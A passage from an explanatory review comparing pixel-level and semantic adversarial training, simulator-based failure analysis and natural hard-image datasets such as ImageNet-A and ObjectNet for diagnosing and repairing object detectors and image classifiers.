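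To check the labels, three people judged each of 250 real and 250 edited objects. By majority vote, the label was right for 99% of the real objects and 93% of the edited ones. When asked how typical the objects looked on a scale from 1 to 5, people mostly gave the real ones 4 or 5 and the edited ones between 2 and 3. Among real objects, the detector's accuracy was 35–40% on those that people found unusual and over 70% on the most typical ones. This suggests the attack exaggerates a weakness the detector already has with real photographs.

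### Did the repair carry over to real photographs?

Shetty and colleagues then added attacked images to the training set and fine-tuned the last layers of YOLOv3. They tested the fine-tuned model on real photographs from COCO, Pascal VOC and UnRel, which shows objects in unusual relationships and settings. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

| Training | COCO | Pascal VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
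| Original detector | 46.1 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| Further training on real images only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Attack without the template constraint | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
| Constrained attack, one object | 46.7 | 67.3 | 39.4 |
| Constrained attack, two objects, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment and one round of the two-object attack | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

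Training on examples from the constrained attack improved the detector on all three sets, most of all on UnRel. Training on examples from the unconstrained attack made the detector worse than the original. Both attacks used the same generative network, so this is good evidence that the realism of the examples affects their value for training. It doesn't show how training on pixel perturbations would compare, because the unconstrained attack still changed an object's appearance through the network instead of changing its pixels directly. The main paper reports no detector trained on pixel perturbations.

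Much of the gain may be possible without an attack. AutoAugment did nearly as well as four rounds of the constrained attack. PSIS, an earlier method that swaps similarly shaped objects of the same class, reached 46.7, 67.5 and 39.8, about the same as the single-object attack. The four rounds also seem to have involved more training than the control with real images.

Combining the attack with AutoAugment did raise the scores by another 0.5 to 1.1 points, though, so the two probably don't correct exactly the same weaknesses. Shetty and colleagues would have had to train another detector on random mixtures of the templates to find out whether the search for errors matters. The nearest control in their table uses whichever single template fools the detector most, and it did barely better than further training with real images.

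A second experiment also suggests that realistic changes help more. On BDD100k, a set of driving pictures from the United States, training on examples from the usual attack raised mAP by only 0.1 over further training on real images. The dataset has just ten classes, which are quite distinct, so the attack had to change an object's appearance drastically to change the detector's output. When Shetty and colleagues limited the attack to making the detector miss objects, the changes became more realistic and the gain rose to 0.7. The retrained detector also improved on pictures from Chinese cities, but by only 0.4.

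### A more realistic attack compared with Det-AdvProp

Another study compared a more realistic attack with pixel perturbations on COCO photographs. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, used VQGAN, a generative network that represents a picture as a grid of entries from a fixed list of learned visual patterns. If $Q(x)$ is the picture that VQGAN redraws from the grid for image $x$, the training example is

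$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=Q\big(x+\alpha\,\nabla_{\hat x}L(\theta,\hat x,y)\big),\qquad \hat x=Q(x)$$

The attack first changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. VQGAN then redraws the image, replacing each patch with the nearest pattern on its list. The size of the change has no fixed limit, but the final image contains only what VQGAN can produce. On a standard measure of distance from real images, these examples scored 14.65, compared with 65.18 for ordinary pixel perturbations.

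Mao and colleagues trained small versions of two detectors in three ways. Each cell gives mAP on clean COCO images, then on the corrupted images of COCO-C.

| Detector and image size | Ordinary training | Det-AdvProp | Redrawn examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-Lite0, 320 pixels | 26.4 / 16.1 | 26.3 / 16.4 | 27.3 / 17.9 |
| EfficientDet-Lite1, 384 pixels | 31.5 / 19.4 | 31.8 / 20.2 | 32.3 / 21.3 |
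| YOLOv3, 320 pixels | 35.9 / 18.4 | 35.7 / 19.3 | 36.0 / 20.6 |
| YOLOv3, 416 pixels | 40.3 / 21.2 | 40.7 / 22.6 | 40.4 / 23.4 |

The redrawn examples beat Det-AdvProp on corrupted images in every test, by 0.8 to 1.5 points. On clean images they did better in three tests out of four, and only EfficientDet-Lite0 gained as much as one point. The comparison leaves out large detectors because VQGAN needs too much memory for large images. Chen and colleagues had found that Det-AdvProp helped large detectors most, so these tests probably cover the detectors it helps least.

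VQGAN's patterns also make the pictures more realistic, but nobody could name the property of a photograph that the attack changed. If these examples train a detector better than raw pixel perturbations do, it is not because a developer can describe the changes. This counts against equating nameable changes with useful training examples.

Some of the gain may come from redrawing the images rather than from the attack. Mao and colleagues tested this on classifiers by setting $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the attack. Accuracy on clean images stayed high, but robustness was the lowest of all the settings. They did not report the same test for detectors. The attack therefore probably matters for corrupted images, but the small gains on clean images could have another cause.

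Pixel attacks can be improved too. In Mao and colleagues' tests, a transformer classifier trained with Pyramid Adversarial Training, which perturbs pixels in a more structured way, reached 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% when trained on the redrawn examples. It also did better on sketches but worse on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A (23.2% compared with 30.2%).

### Deformed cars seen by a laser scanner

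The best-controlled comparison concerns detectors that use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and records a scene as a cloud of points. The lidar counterpart of a pixel perturbation is an attack that moves each point separately, within a limit, and can scatter points in ways that no solid car would produce.

*3D-VField* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2021) instead deforms whole cars. Each point can move only along the line between it and the sensor, and neighbouring points must move smoothly together. The attack learns a small set of deformations that apply to many cars and move each point by at most 30 centimetres. A person could describe the result as a dented or unusually shaped car.

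They trained the PointPillars detector on KITTI, recorded in Germany, and tested it without further tuning on Waymo, which has real scenes from the United States. The table gives the detector's average precision for vehicles at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

| Training on KITTI | AP on Waymo |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.86 |
| Attack on each point separately | 39.86 |
| Random deformations with both constraints | 41.62 |
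| Learned deformations without the constraints | 40.95 |
| Learned deformations with both constraints | 44.61 |

The last three rows compare the effects of the attack and of realistic deformations, separately and together. Plausible random deformations helped by 0.8 points, an unconstrained attack by 0.1, and the constrained attack by 3.8. Accuracy on KITTI itself hardly changed. The constrained attack made the detector miss 63.4% of cars, compared with 95.9% for the attack on separate points, so an attack that causes more errors doesn't necessarily produce better training data.

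These gains depended heavily on the number of groups into which the cars were sorted. Lehner and colleagues used 12 groups, based on the cars' orientation towards the sensor, and learned separate deformations for each. The score on Waymo fell to 40.43 with a single group and 40.30 with 360, both slightly below ordinary training. The same deformations also improved two other detectors, by 1.1 and 6.3 points, although the attack had not targeted them. So the effect is probably real, but its size in a new setting would be hard to predict.

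Cars in the two countries differ in size, so Lehner and colleagues also rescaled the German cars to match the average American dimensions and fine-tuned the detector on them. This raised its score to 49.27, a gain more than twice that from the deformations. Adding the deformations raised it to 51.32. The rescaling used information about the American data that was not available to the attack, but it is the kind of repair that critics of pixel perturbations have in mind, where developers know what to change because they can state what is different.

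### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies give more evidence that training on pixel perturbations doesn't protect models against semantic attacks, but most test classifiers and don't retrain any model on the semantic examples. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds another object, a new setting or a different visual property to the caption. An image generator draws the edited caption, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still there. The program keeps the picture that most misleads a classifier and edits its caption again, for up to three rounds.

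An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did no better on these pictures than an ordinary one. Neither did networks trained to withstand other kinds of shift, so the failure wasn't specific to training on pixel perturbations. Pictures generated from unedited captions lowered accuracy by no more than one point, so the generator alone does not explain the errors.

*SemanticAdv* (2019) found a similar gap with an attack that edits named attributes of an image. A model trained against pixel changes of up to 8 levels classified 46.7% of PGD examples correctly, but only 10% of the semantic ones. The diffusion attack by Collins and colleagues also fooled adversarially trained classifiers.

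All of these tests measure worst-case performance. A classifier can fail them and still have improved on ordinary difficult pictures, as Xie and colleagues' networks did on ImageNet-A after training on pixel perturbations. The results are therefore evidence against pixel training as a defence against semantic attacks, but they show less about its value for photographs that nobody has chosen to fool a model.

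Retraining a classifier on the generated pictures without human checks would also teach it some wrong labels. Sivakumar and colleagues asked people to check 699 pictures before the detector filtered them. Of the pictures the detector then accepted, they judged that about one in six did not contain the required object. Choosing the hardest of the accepted pictures could raise that share.

*PAPT++* (2026) alternates between generating images that are difficult for the current classifier and training on them, with limits meant to preserve the images' meaning. *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (2023) also studies classifiers, and compares training on realistic adversarial examples with training on PGD examples. Models trained on the realistic examples generally did better on new data, and mixing in PGD examples lowered some models'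 results. This fits the data-manifold argument in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018).

Training detectors on realistic adversarial examples is often difficult because it requires a suitable generator. *ARMOR* (2026), which concerns aerial pictures, describes such training as successful on toy problems. Approximating the data manifold with a generative model takes about 10,000 images, even when starting from an existing model, and ready-made generators may not suit a particular application. A developer with few aerial photographs therefore can't easily produce realistic examples, while pixel perturbations need no generator.

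*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted generated objects into street photographs and tested detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. An object's position seemed to matter more than what it was, and some detectors repeatedly missed objects in the same parts of a scene. The researchers plan to photograph real objects in those positions and retrain detectors on the pictures. If the detectors miss the real objects too, the fault is not limited to generated images.

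### Which comparison is still missing?

Each of the four detector studies lacks something needed to settle the question. The table shows which controls they used for detectors.

| Study | Trains on pixel or point attacks too | Trains on random changes too | Tests on real scenes | Uses nameable changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shetty and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
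| Mao and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lehner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with lidar only |

Together, the experiments support the claim that attacks produce better training data when their outputs stay realistic. Shetty and colleagues found this with photographs, and Lehner and colleagues with lidar, when they removed the constraints from their own methods. The first experiment also supports the narrower claim that a fixed batch of pixel perturbations does not repair errors caused by moved and reshaped cars.

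None of the four studies can show that an example repairs a detector better because a person can name the change. To test that, a researcher would have to compare nameable changes with unnameable ones that are equally realistic and difficult. The studies also don't establish that semantic training beats pixel training for cameras on real roads.

A direct test would give four copies of one detector the same amount of extra training. One copy would train on pixel perturbations, as in Det-AdvProp, another on semantic attacks, a third on random semantic changes and a fourth on newly collected photographs. The test would then measure each copy's recall and mAP on real photographs from a city and a camera absent from the training data. Testing the copies on new attacks of both kinds would show whether any had gained resistance to one kind but lost resistance to the other.

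## How are separate failures turned into a description of what to change?

A developer can look for a shared cause by recording the properties of every failing scene, finding combinations that recur, and checking whether new scenes with those properties fail too. This is easiest in a simulator, where a program sets most properties of each scene. Researchers have used this method to find descriptions that predict new failures well. It is less clear how to use them, because adding pictures of the described failures to the training data has sometimes worked worse than adding more varied pictures.

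### A table of errors

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, applied this idea to SqueezeDet, the small driving detector that Jain and colleagues later attacked with altered street scenes. Their program places pictures of cars on pictures of roads, using 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. Fourteen values describe each scene, including the background, the number and positions of the cars, the brightness and the contrast. The search runs as follows:

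1. Choose the fourteen values.
2. Draw the scene. The program has placed the cars itself, so it can calculate the correct boxes.
3. Run SqueezeDet. The scene is a counterexample if precision or recall on it is below 75%.
4. Save the counterexample for retraining, and enter its properties as a row in an error table.

The table also has columns for properties that follow from these choices, such as a car's colour, the direction it faces and whether the road runs through a forest. For properties without a natural order, the analysis finds the most common combinations. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

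Thirteen cases out of 500 are weak support for that conclusion unless the combination is rare among all the scenes the program draws. The detector's error rate on such scenes is

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{pattern})=\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{error})\;P(\text{error})}{P(\text{pattern})}$$

The pattern appeared in 2.6% of the errors, and in a separate random search about 1% of scenes caused an error. If 0.1% of all scenes contain the pattern, the detector fails on about 26% of those scenes, which would be a serious fault. If 2.6% of all scenes contain it, the detector fails on 1% of those scenes, the same rate as for scenes in general. The paper does not report how common the pattern was across all scenes.

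For ordered properties such as brightness, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. They ran it twice and got nearly the same result. The sideways position of the first car had the largest value (0.74 and 0.77), ahead of brightness (0.45 and 0.44). They concluded from the first run that the detector was not robust to changes in position, but from the second that it was more sensitive to image quality than to position. The method can't show which conclusion is right, because it describes how the errors differ from each other and doesn't compare them with the scenes the detector got right.

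### What did retraining on the errors achieve?

The table was still useful for finding more errors. When the researchers limited the search to the combinations they had identified from it, 10,000 tries produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 for random sampling. But a Halton sequence, which spreads the samples evenly over all the possible values, found 287 without the table, so most of the improvement over random sampling didn't require any diagnosis.

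In the main experiment, the researchers trained SqueezeDet on 1,500 scenes. They then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each search method, added half to the training data and kept half for testing. The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, over five test sets of counterexamples.

| Pictures added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of old scenes | +4.9 | +4.5 |
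| Counterexamples from random search | +14.4 | +14.6 |
| Counterexamples from a Halton sequence | +16.1 | +14.6 |
| Counterexamples from a search that moves towards earlier errors | +16.1 | +6.2 |
| Counterexamples forced to differ from each other | +15.0 | +14.3 |

Adding 250 scenes chosen with the error table worked about as well as adding 750 from random search. Precision on a mixed test set rose from 64.1% to 76.6% with the 250 scenes and to 77.0% with the 750. This is the best evidence that the table captured something useful about the detector.

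The comparison with standard augmentation is less informative. The counterexamples added new scenes to the training data and the copies didn't, so some of the advantage may come from novelty. Training on another 750 new scenes, not selected for errors, would have tested this. Dreossi and colleagues also argue that changes with a meaning in the application make better training data than changes to pixel values, but they didn't compare the two. The same program generated all the training and test pictures.

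They also repeated the search and retraining several times. Finding enough counterexamples took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. Precision on ordinary scenes rose slightly, from 98.5% to as much as 99.7%. The growing search time is more convincing than the gains in the table, because it suggests new errors had become rarer, at least among scenes made from those cars and roads.

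### Measuring how well a description predicts failure

The missing error rate is easy to measure if a program can draw new scenes that fit the description. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, did this with Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes. A Scenic program can specify, for example, that a car stands on a traffic island 5 to 20 metres ahead at some time between 6 am and 6 pm. A simulator then draws as many different such scenes as the developer wants. Kim and colleagues used the video game Grand Theft Auto V as the simulator and SqueezeDet as the detector.

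They wrote programs for four traffic situations and drew 950 training scenes from each. A result counted as correct if its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, was above 0.8:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Standard algorithms then searched for short rules that separated the failures from the successes. Kim and colleagues added each failure rule to the Scenic program, drew 500 new scenes and counted the failures.

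| Situation | Failures without the rule | Failures with it | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car crosses a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | One car model, less than 9 metres away |
| One car hides another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | Nearer car within 11.3 metres, after 7:30 am, any weather but "neutral" |
| Three cars merge, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | Before 8 am, "neutral" weather, limits on one car's direction and another's colour |
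| Two cars intrude into the lane or its edge | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three particular car models, limits on two cars' colours |

The first rule is surprising, because one would expect a detector to do better on a close car than on a distant one. It also suggests collecting more pictures of cars at close range. The fourth rule shows that a description can be readable and accurate without suggesting a repair. It predicts failures too, but three particular models in particular colours will rarely meet on a real road, and the rule doesn't explain why they cause trouble.

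The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. In the fourth situation, the four versions Kim and colleagues tried gave rules with failure rates from 9.9% to 57.3%, and the rule with the lowest rate was no better than no rule. The table shows the best version for each situation, but a developer would have to test all four to know which one that is.

A rule also can't include anything the simulator doesn't record. The game sometimes added pedestrians the program hadn't asked for, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues suspect that this weakened the second rule. They propose using the rules to retrain the detector but don't report doing so.

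### Confirming a cause by removing it

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) combined Scenic, several search methods and error tables in one toolkit that tests a whole system against a specification. In one simulated drive, a neural network failed to detect traffic cones because the car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed.

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, then used the toolkit on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and direction from a camera on the wing, and a controller uses those estimates to steer. The study is unusual because it found failures, confirmed a cause and retrained the network, though TaxiNet is not an object detector.

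Each simulated run lasted 30 seconds and started up to 8 metres from the centreline. If $d(t)$ is the distance from the centreline in metres after $t$ seconds, the specification was

$$\text{for some } t_0\le 10:\quad d(t)\le 1.5 \;\text{ for all } t\in[t_0,30]$$

TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. The researchers plotted the results against each property of the scene. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. On clear afternoons, its performance varied from one time to the next for no obvious reason.

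The researchers compared pictures and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than a frequent entry in an error table, because only the suspected cause had changed. They tested the controller similarly, by giving it the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every failed run now met the specification, so the fault was in the network.

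### Should a developer collect only the failures?

Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on new sets of images, each the same size as the original set.

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Varied scenes, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied scenes, spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

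Most of the improvement came from varied images that didn't target any particular failure. The same Scenic program generated those images and the test runs, so part of the gain probably came from training on images that more closely matched the tests. Targeting the crossing added only a few points. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the crossing but still strayed several metres from the centreline, and it did worse than before on the rest of the runway.

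In another experiment, the researchers took the network that had reached 82% and trained it further with 20% more images. It reached 85% when the added images showed more varied scenes, and stayed at 82% when they came from a search that had learned where failures were common. It fell to 73% when they came only from the crossing, even though the crossing was a weak point.

One possible reason is that the extra pictures changed what the network treated as normal. Another is that the crossing hides the markings the network needs, so more pictures of crossings may teach it little. In the second case, the description is still useful, but engineers would need a different repair, such as adding another sensor or preventing the system from steering across runway crossings on its own.

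### Finding rare groups in real photographs

A photograph doesn't come with a list of its properties, so someone or something has to label them first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, use labels such as hair colour, skin tone and emotion, which can come from a dataset's own annotations or from AI models that answer questions about pictures. The program then looks for groups of pictures $S$ that are both rare and difficult:

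$$|S|<\rho\,|D| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Acc}(S)<\mathrm{Acc}(D)-\epsilon$$

$D$ is the whole set of pictures. In the main experiments, a group had to make up less than 5% of the set ($\rho=0.05$) and have an accuracy at least one percentage point below average ($\epsilon=0.01$, which is unrelated to attacks here).

SafeFix repairs the model by editing ordinary training photographs so that they belong to such a group. An image generator follows the outlines of the original photograph and changes, for example, the hair to red. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image, then checks whether the edit worked and the label still fits. About 70–80% of the edited photographs passed.

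One task was to tell whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. Adding 1,000 edited pictures to 80,000 real ones raised a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69%. An older method, which generates pictures from a text prompt alone, reached 90.93%. Most of the difference between the two methods came from editing real photographs, since accuracy was 91.35% even without the filter. The number of rare, difficult groups fell from 10 to 4 on this task and from 13 to 7 on a task with ten kinds of object.

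It is doubtful that these gains came mainly from the groups that SafeFix had diagnosed. After training with 10,000 edited pictures, ResNet-18 classified about 206 more of the 20,000 validation photographs correctly. Of the 621 photographs of people with red hair, it classified only eight more correctly, 567 instead of 559. The other targeted groups, people with brown skin or a sad expression, may have gained more. On the object task, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points for pink objects and 9.8 for fabric objects, but each group had fewer than 130 validation pictures, so each gain amounts to about a dozen pictures at most.

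Xu and colleagues also used the same validation photographs to find the difficult groups and to measure the repair. Some groups probably looked difficult by chance in one training run, and these would tend to improve after any retraining. Measuring the repair on new photographs would remove this doubt.

A better test of the diagnosis compared yellow and red hair in another classifier, a version of CLIP. Both colours were rare, but only yellow hair was also difficult for the classifier. Adding pictures of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding pictures of people with red hair lowered accuracy on that group by 0.81 points. This suggests that rarity alone is a poor reason to add pictures. SafeFix has been tested only on classifiers, and it can't discover a fault involving a property missing from its list.

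### Starting from the description

A developer can also start with known operating conditions and test each one. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) presents SemProbe, a tool for doing this, and demonstrates it on a camera system that detects hands near a saw blade. Collecting real pictures of every dangerous situation would be difficult for this task. The user marks part of a real picture and chooses a condition from a list, and an image generator redraws that part. SemProbe then runs the detector on both versions. The table shows the change in the detector's results, in percentage points.

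| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy sawdust | −26 | −39 |
| Cut-resistant hand covering | −15 | −27 |
| Low light | −12 | −20 |
| Motion blur on the hand | −1 | −1 |

An engineer can use these figures to decide what to fix first. Sawdust and gloves need attention before motion blur, and both are easy to photograph with the saw switched off. The loss of recall matters most because someone could lose a finger if the detector misses a hand. However, the generator may have hidden the hand or drawn it badly, so the engineer should confirm the result with a few real photographs. Steckhan and colleagues don't report retraining the detector.

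### Can a pixel attack show where a detector looks?

Other researchers have tried to use the attack itself to explain the fault. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes BlackCAtt, which first looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for a detection. The detector still finds the object when the rest of the picture is covered, but loses it if any pixels in the set are covered too. BlackCAtt then perturbs only pixels in this set.

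The researchers measured how much of each set $M$ lies inside the detector's own box $B$:

$$\mathrm{FIN}=\frac{|M\cap B|}{|M|}$$

For 62.45% of the sets, this was less than 1, so the detection depended partly on pixels outside the box. A single outside pixel is enough for a set to count, so the figure doesn't show that the background was usually important. It clearly was in some pictures; for example, slightly blurring the area around a cake made a YOLO detector stop detecting the cake, although the cake filled most of the picture. Across all the pictures, one such change outside the box removed YOLO's detection 3.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% for changes inside it.

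Restricting an attack to these pixels also means it changes much less of the picture. Square Attack, an existing method, normally changes 98.7% of a picture's values. With the restriction, it changed 7.2%, and its success rate in removing detections fell only from 27.7% to 24.0%.

The location is a useful clue for a developer. If a detector needs the sofa to recognise the cat, the developer can collect pictures of cats in other places. But BlackCAtt returns a set of pixels and doesn't identify the sofa, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues stress that the set need not make sense to a person. A picture may also have several sufficient sets, of which BlackCAtt finds one, so the detector might recognise the same cat without the sofa. The researchers suggest using the attacks in adversarial training but haven't tested this.

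### Attacks made of recognisable features

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, share the critics' view that pixel perturbations teach people little about a network. Their attack uses an image generator to make a patch and pastes it into photographs. The search adjusts the generator's internal values by $\delta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(f(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big]+L_{\text{reg}}$$

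$A$ is the photograph $x$ with the patch at position $l$, after a random transformation $t$ such as a rotation. The first term rewards patches that make the network $f$ choose the attacker's class $y_{\text{target}}$, and the second discourages fine, noisy patterns. Because the search averages over many photographs and positions, the patch has to contain something that the network associates with the target class more generally, rather than something that depends on the details of one picture.

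Patches that made a network mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network mistakes bees near colourful balls for flies. But the patches might have worked because of some hidden pattern, so the researchers tested the idea by pasting a picture of a traffic light, a real object with coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee. The network had been 55% confident that the photograph showed a bee. After the change, it was 97% confident that the photograph showed a fly.

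Unlike the pixel perturbations in earlier experiments, these attacks led to a description in words that correctly predicted a new error. There is little evidence of how often this works. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects, and they show the six photographs out of 50 on which the chosen object had the strongest effect. A person also had to look at the patches and guess what mattered.

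*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) replaces the guess with a search method called SNAFUE. It finds natural pictures that the network represents in nearly the same way as the artificial patches, then keeps the ones that fool the network best. SNAFUE reproduced all the known successful attacks of this kind without human help.

### Can people find the fault from such pictures?

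A diagnosis is hard to check when nobody knows the true fault, so Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in an image classifier for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). One fault made the classifier label many photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Others were triggered by a pasted sticker or a change of style, such as a wood texture across the whole picture.

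Nine tools then produced pictures meant to reveal what triggered each fault. For each tool, a different group of 100 people saw its pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Feature-level attacks and SNAFUE were among the best tools, ahead of patches that an attack built directly from pixels. But people chose correctly no more than half the time on average with any tool, and none of the tools worked for changes of style.

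This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether recognisable features make an attack better at diagnosis, and the results suggest that they do. But the pixel patches were large and visible, so the results may not apply to tiny perturbations. The researchers also warn that planted faults are usually strong and may be easier to find than natural ones.

Entrants in a later competition on the same kind of task set a new record, but *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) still concluded that helping people diagnose such faults reliably is difficult. The third-placed entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), lists words for the concepts that a network associates with a class. Its developers used it to identify all four of the competition's secret faults, so an expert who can keep testing a network may do much better than a volunteer who sees ten pictures. But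 they knew there were four faults to find, whereas the developer of an ordinary detector doesn't know how many faults it has or whether each has a cause that a person could name.

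## Are failures on real, unaltered images a better guide?

Instead of attacking the model, a developer can collect real photographs that it gets wrong. These test a repair better than pixel perturbations do, because such pictures are known to occur. They are a weaker guide to what needs fixing, because a photograph usually differs from the training pictures in several ways at once. The large gains on such photographs have also come from bigger models and more training data, with little sign of targeted repair.

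### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that fool ImageNet classifiers. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding pairs so alike that a mistake would be excusable, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They then worked as follows:

1. Download photographs of each class from iNaturalist (a site where people post labelled pictures of wildlife), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
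2. Run two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. Discard the photograph if either version gets any crop right or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs of each confusion, such as a lynx labelled as a Persian cat, so that common mistakes don't dominate.
4. Pick out by hand the clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

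Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. Filtering with classifiers left 8,925, and limiting how often the same confusion could appear left 1,452. Graduate students then picked 80. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs across all its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could label about 90% of them correctly.

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet pictures in these classes right, but a newly trained copy of ResNet-50 got only 2.17% of ImageNet-A right. Unlike Nakkiran's perturbations, these photographs transferred to the new copy, so the cause must be something the copies share. Other designs shared it too, since AlexNet scored 1.77% and DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%.

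These scores don't show how often a classifier fails in use. The 80 dragonfly images are about one in a thousand of those downloaded, and the selection favoured the worst failures. A developer needs a random sample to estimate a failure rate.

### What improved the scores?

Hendrycks and colleagues then looked for changes that would help.

| Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
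| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, textures replaced in training pictures | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50, parts of pictures pasted into others (CutMix) | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as many pictures | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-50, a redesigned ResNet | 14.59% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

The table is weak evidence against pixel perturbations. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%, a difference of only 37 photographs out of 7,500, and a network that starts near zero has little accuracy to lose. Xie and colleagues' AdvProp method, by contrast, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, but it used a much stronger network and kept clean images in the training.

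Part of the gain from new designs may come from how the photographs were selected. Photographs that one network gets wrong are likely to be hardest for similar networks, so a different design can score higher without being better on photographs in general. This can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet is also quite different from ResNet-50 and did no better.

In the most direct test of whether training on ImageNet-A can repair a model, ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on 80% of the photographs, about 30 per class, and tested on the rest. Accuracy stayed below 2%. One likely reason is that the photographs have little in common except that ResNet-50 got them wrong. Learning to recognise a dragonfly in an unusual colour may not help with one on an unusual background. This was a single experiment with one fairly small network, so such training might still work in other settings.

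### From a photograph to a cause

After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that classifiers associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. The classifiers also labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. These patterns suggest what images to collect, such as snowy scenes without shovels, but the researchers didn't measure how well the patterns predict errors on new photographs.

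A photograph of a snowy street may also be dark, cluttered and taken from an odd angle, and any of these could have caused the error. A developer can test one possible cause by changing it, as Fremont and colleagues did when they switched off the shadows. Hendrycks and colleagues changed the colours of a picture that a classifier had confidently mislabelled "banana", and the classifier then got it right, which is good evidence that colour caused that error. A developer could test other failures in the same way with a tool such as SemProbe.

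### Photographs taken to order

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) varied how objects were photographed instead of selecting images that models got wrong. They paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, a program randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations, and an animation on the worker's phone showed how to pose the object. They checked all 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. In 23% of cases, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object.

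On the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, six leading classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. Seven people named the objects in ObjectNet scenes correctly about 95% of the time.

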